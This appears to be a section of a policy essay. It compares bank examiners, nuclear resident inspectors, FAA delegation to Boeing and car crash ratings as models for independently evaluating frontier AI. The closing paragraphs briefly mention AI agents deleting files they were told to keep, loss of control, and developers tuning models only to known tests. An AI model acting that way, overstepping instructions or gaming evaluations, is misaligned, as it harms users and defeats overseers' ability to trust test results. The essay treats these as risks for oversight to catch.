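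In 2001 the lead examiner at Riggs Bank for the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) advised his superiors against formal action, because the bank had promised to improve. The OCC then discovered that Riggs had spent two years hiding the accounts of Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, from examiners. In July 2002 the lead examiner told his staff to keep their memorandum on those accounts out of the agency's electronic files. About a month later he accepted a job at Riggs. The Senate staff concluded that he had become "much too close" to the bank.

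His superiors also failed to act, accepting his advice in 2001 and taking no action over the Pinochet accounts in 2002. The OCC did not issue an enforcement order until 2003, and regulators first fined the bank in 2004. Critical press reports preceded the OCC's main actions, which supports giving evaluators a right to publish. The Riggs case also shows why a lead evaluator should not be able to keep colleagues' findings from the people who decide how to respond.

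One scandal doesn't show how often examiners become too friendly, but other reviews described milder forms of the problem. A 2009 study for the New York Federal Reserve found "excessive deference" to banks, according to Bloomberg News. Examiners based in the banks relied on good relations with bankers to do their jobs and were reluctant to press for changes.

In 2013 a team of current and former supervisors, mostly from Australia, Canada and Singapore, reviewed how the OCC oversaw large banks (OCC, 2013). Lead examiners already changed banks every five years, but some of their staff stayed at one bank much longer. The team warned that these staff could become stale, grow too familiar with managers, and assume that a bank's controls were adequate because they had never seen better ones. It recommended rotating all examiners and moving most of them out of the banks into shared offices. Compliance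 Week reported that the OCC then planned to keep fewer examiners on site.

An AI evaluator would face the same temptations and have fewer other employers to choose from. METR has already had to deal with a job offer from Anthropic to a member of its assessment team. The Senate staff's remedy was to bar examiners from joining a bank for a year after examining it. Such a ban is easier to impose on a large agency's staff than on the few dozen people who can assess a frontier model, some of whom might refuse the work. Shared offices are easier to copy. Evaluators could spend part of each week with colleagues who assess other developers, if they kept each company's secrets.

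### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

In 1978 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began stationing inspectors full-time at American nuclear power plants. Until then, visiting inspectors had spent much of their time reviewing records instead of watching the work. Each plant now has at least two resident inspectors, and the agency employs about 150, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. They visit control rooms, watch tests and repairs, and ask plant workers about safety concerns. They sometimes inspect at night or on weekends.

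The inspectors are federal employees, so a plant's owner cannot choose or dismiss them. Plants pay for part of the NRC's work through fees, but these go to the agency, not the inspector. An inspector can stay at one plant for no more than seven years. The NRC discourages inspectors from attending social events with plant staff, and they must tell their managers about any existing relationships there. These rules matter because most inspectors live near the plant, often in small communities.

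A resident inspector who finds a significant problem tells the plant's operators and reports it to NRC managers, but the agency decides whether to take enforcement action. The inspector's influence comes from the agency's powers. In March 1987, for example, the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty.

Nobody has measured how much safer resident inspectors make nuclear plants the way Kandrac and Schlusche measured the effect of supervisors. Every operating plant got inspectors within a few years, which left no comparison group, and the industry changed in many other ways after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The programme is therefore good evidence that a government can keep independent staff inside private companies for decades, but much weaker evidence that doing so prevents accidents.

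Its history also shows that protecting independence can reduce expertise. Limiting how long inspectors stay at a plant prevents some friendships with staff, but it also removes people who know the plant well. An NRC paper on this trade-off (1997) reported that resident inspectors had become less experienced and that departures from the programme had risen in each of the previous four years. The NRC (2013) kept the seven-year limit at each plant but let inspectors move between plants indefinitely, which preserves their general expertise.

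Government inspectors also depend on their government's priorities. In March 2026 the NRC announced changes that would cut routine inspection hours at nuclear plants by an estimated 38%, citing the plants' consistently good performance. Each plant keeps its two resident inspectors. In September the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter questioning whether the agency had studied the combined effect of this and many other reforms on safety and independent oversight. An AI agency could likewise keep its evaluators in place but reduce their work.

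The draft SAFE AI Act would create a similar programme for AI companies, but rotation would be harder there. Nuclear plants mostly sell electricity in different places, so an inspector can use lessons from one plant at the next. An evaluator who moved from OpenAI to Google would know a direct competitor's secrets. Seven years between rotations would also be too long in a field where a model can become obsolete within months.

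### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

American law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate part of the certification of aircraft to their manufacturers, under a programme that Good Morning America describes as mandated by Congress. At Boeing, employees known as authorised representatives do this work. AirInsight explains that they check on the FAA's behalf that systems and designs meet the agency's requirements.

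The arrangement is practical because Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than officials do, and the FAA could not easily hire enough specialists to replace them. American air travel also became very safe while the FAA was delegating this kind of work. But the representatives depend on Boeing for their pay and careers, so their position is much like that of safety staff at an AI company, except that they also have a legal duty to the government.

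Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames Boeing's faulty technical assumptions, its managers' lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The majority party's staff wrote the report.

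The investigators found several cases in which representatives did not give the FAA important safety information. One representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not report them to the agency, and the design did not change enough to address them, according to Business Jet Traveler. Boeing also did not disclose a simulator test in which one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. Federal guidelines assumed a response within four seconds. Boeing had no legal duty to disclose the result, and the committee recommended creating one.

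Boeing had evidence of pressure on its representatives before the crashes. In a 2016 internal survey described in the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had perceived undue pressure. The survey also found that 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it, which helps explain the representatives' silence. Claims Journal (2020) reported that the FAA sent Boeing letters in June 2019 and March 2020 about possible undue pressure.

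The problem extended beyond Boeing. A Senate Commerce Committee report based on whistleblowers' accounts describes an engineer who had to test General Electric engines on the FAA's behalf while preparing them to pass. He said this "would cross a line that should not be crossed". His position resembles that of an AI safety researcher who both trains a model to behave well and certifies that it does.

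Pressure on the representatives was one of several failures, so independent employees might not have prevented the crashes. FAA officials were not always independent either. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) notes the finding that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". Replacing company employees with civil servants would not have solved that problem.

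Competition contributed to the pressure. Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 because Airbus was already winning orders for the more efficient A320neo. Boeing wanted 737 pilots to be able to fly the new aircraft without expensive simulator training, and describing MCAS as a minor addition helped to avoid that training. This resembles a race model in which the company that is behind takes fewer precautions to save time. The accidents were then very expensive for Boeing, because regulators around the world grounded the MAX from March 2019 and the FAA did not clear it to fly again until November 2020.

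Congress changed the programme in December 2020 but kept it. The new law gave the FAA a say in appointing each representative and made it an offence, punishable by fines, for a company's managers to interfere with the representatives' work. A legislature that wanted AI companies' employees to do part of a government's testing could start with these protections. It should also let the employees contact the government agency directly, because people who fear for their jobs are unlikely to report problems even when they have a duty to.

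### Crash ratings and the car market

In 1979 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began publishing the results of tests in which cars hit a barrier at 35 miles per hour. The law required protection only at 30. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, has run crash tests since 1995, and Euro NCAP has published ratings in Europe since 1997. These organisations choose the tests and publish the scores, so a carmaker can't suppress a bad score. The Institute buys most of the cars it tests from ordinary dealers.

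The scores reflect how well cars protect drivers in real crashes. Charles Kahane, a statistician at the US agency, reported in 1994 on head-on collisions between a car that had done well in the agency's test and one that had done badly. After allowing for the cars' weights, he found that the belted driver of the better-scoring car was 20 to 25% less likely to die. Researchers can check the scores this way only because car crashes are common.

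The effect of a score on sales is harder to establish, and two well-known cases had different outcomes. The Rover 100, a small British car, got one star in Euro NCAP's first results in 1997. Its sales collapsed, and Rover stopped making it by the end of the year. But its basic design dated from 1980, so it was near the end of its life anyway. In December 2012, the Toyota Camry got the Institute's worst rating, "poor", in a new test. Its US sales still rose slightly, from about 405,000 that year to about 408,000 the next, though they might have grown faster with a better score.

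The evidence that carmakers changed their designs is much better. Five months after Euro NCAP published its first results, the Volvo S40 earned four stars for protecting its occupants, which manufacturers had complained was impossible when the results came out. Toyota modified the Camry within a year of its "poor" rating, and the new version scored "acceptable", two grades higher.

The test that the Camry failed is the clearest example, because the Institute introduced it in 2012, when most cars were already doing well in the older tests. In this "small overlap" test, only the outer quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits the barrier. The Institute first tested eleven cars from luxury and near-luxury brands, and only three scored good or acceptable. By 2016, according to the Institute, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 models, and about three-quarters of those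 models then earned a good rating. No law required these changes. They are hard to attribute to a general trend towards safer cars, because they matched the test so specifically.

Toyota redesigned the Camry even though its sales held up. It may have feared losing sales later, since Consumer Reports had withdrawn its recommendation of the car and competitors could advertise better scores. If so, a rating can change a company's behaviour without changing many customers' choices, as long as managers believe it might sway customers. An AI rating could work the same way, but it would need to be simple enough for reviewers and competitors to quote, and to come from a body that developers could not choose or silence.

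The ratings also show how companies respond to being measured. In 2016 the Institute repeated the small overlap test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. Only one would have earned a good rating. Some manufacturers had strengthened the side the Institute tested and left the other weaker. The Institute began publishing passenger-side ratings the next year, and carmakers then improved that side too.

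Car safety ratings showed a similar gap between protection for buyers and protection for other people. Euro NCAP scored pedestrian protection from the start, but as a separate rating. Carmakers quickly improved their scores for occupants, while pedestrian scores lagged for years. In 2009 Euro NCAP made pedestrian protection part of the overall star rating, so a car could no longer get top marks by protecting only the people inside. Tsoy's model predicts a similar gap for AI, and the same remedy could work. If an AI model needed both reliability and strong safeguards against helping criminals to earn a single grade, companies would be marketing both when they advertised it.

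### How the four cases compare with AI

| | Legal power behind the checker | What the checker can measure | Number of companies | How fast products change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Banks** | Agency can order changes and impose fines | Loans, capital and losses, though accounting can disguise them | Hundreds or thousands | Months to years |
| **Nuclear plants** | Agency can order a shutdown | Equipment and procedures, against written requirements | A few dozen owners and operators | Decades |
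| **Large aircraft** | Agency can refuse a certificate or ground a fleet | Flight and laboratory tests, less reliably for new software | Two main manufacturers | Years |
| **Car ratings** | None above the legal minimum | Forces on a dummy in a repeatable crash | A dozen or more large manufacturers | A few years between redesigns |
| **Frontier AI** | Mostly voluntary agreements; the SAFE AI Act would let the US government block releases | Results of particular tests, but not overall risk | About five leading developers | Months |

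In these cases, legal power was neither necessary nor sufficient to change what companies did. Crash-test organisations changed the design of cars without legal power, while managers at the OCC and the FAA hesitated to use the considerable power they had. Good measurement seems to explain much of the difference. A carmaker can't easily dispute film of a dummy's head hitting the steering wheel. By contrast, the lead examiner at Riggs could argue that the bank deserved more time, and Boeing could argue that MCAS was a minor change.

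AI evaluations most resemble crash tests when they check for narrow faults, such as an agent deleting files it was told to keep. A standard test could check every developer's agents for that fault, and customers would care about the result. Loss of control and help with biological weapons have no good test, and customer demand for protection against them is not strong. The nuclear model of permanent inspectors backed by an agency that can stop work therefore suits these risks better, though there is less evidence of its effect.

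The small number of developers makes enforcement harder. A bank regulator can close one thrift among hundreds without much effect on borrowers. An agency that blocked one of five leading developers would disrupt millions of users and a large part of the industry, and would probably face the kind of pressure Boeing put on the FAA. But a few dozen inspectors could cover every leading developer, while the two supervisors remaining in 1983 had almost 500 thrifts to watch.

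The biggest obstacle to copying crash ratings is how quickly AI models change. Carmakers had several years to respond to the small overlap test, and it was still useful after they had. The Institute took five years to start rating the passenger's side, and most cars on sale in 2017 were still recognisable versions of those from 2012. In five years a frontier developer would have replaced its models many times. An organisation that rated AI models would have to keep writing new tests and keep some of them secret, so that developers could not prepare only for the tests they knew about, as carmakers could when only the driver's side was rated.
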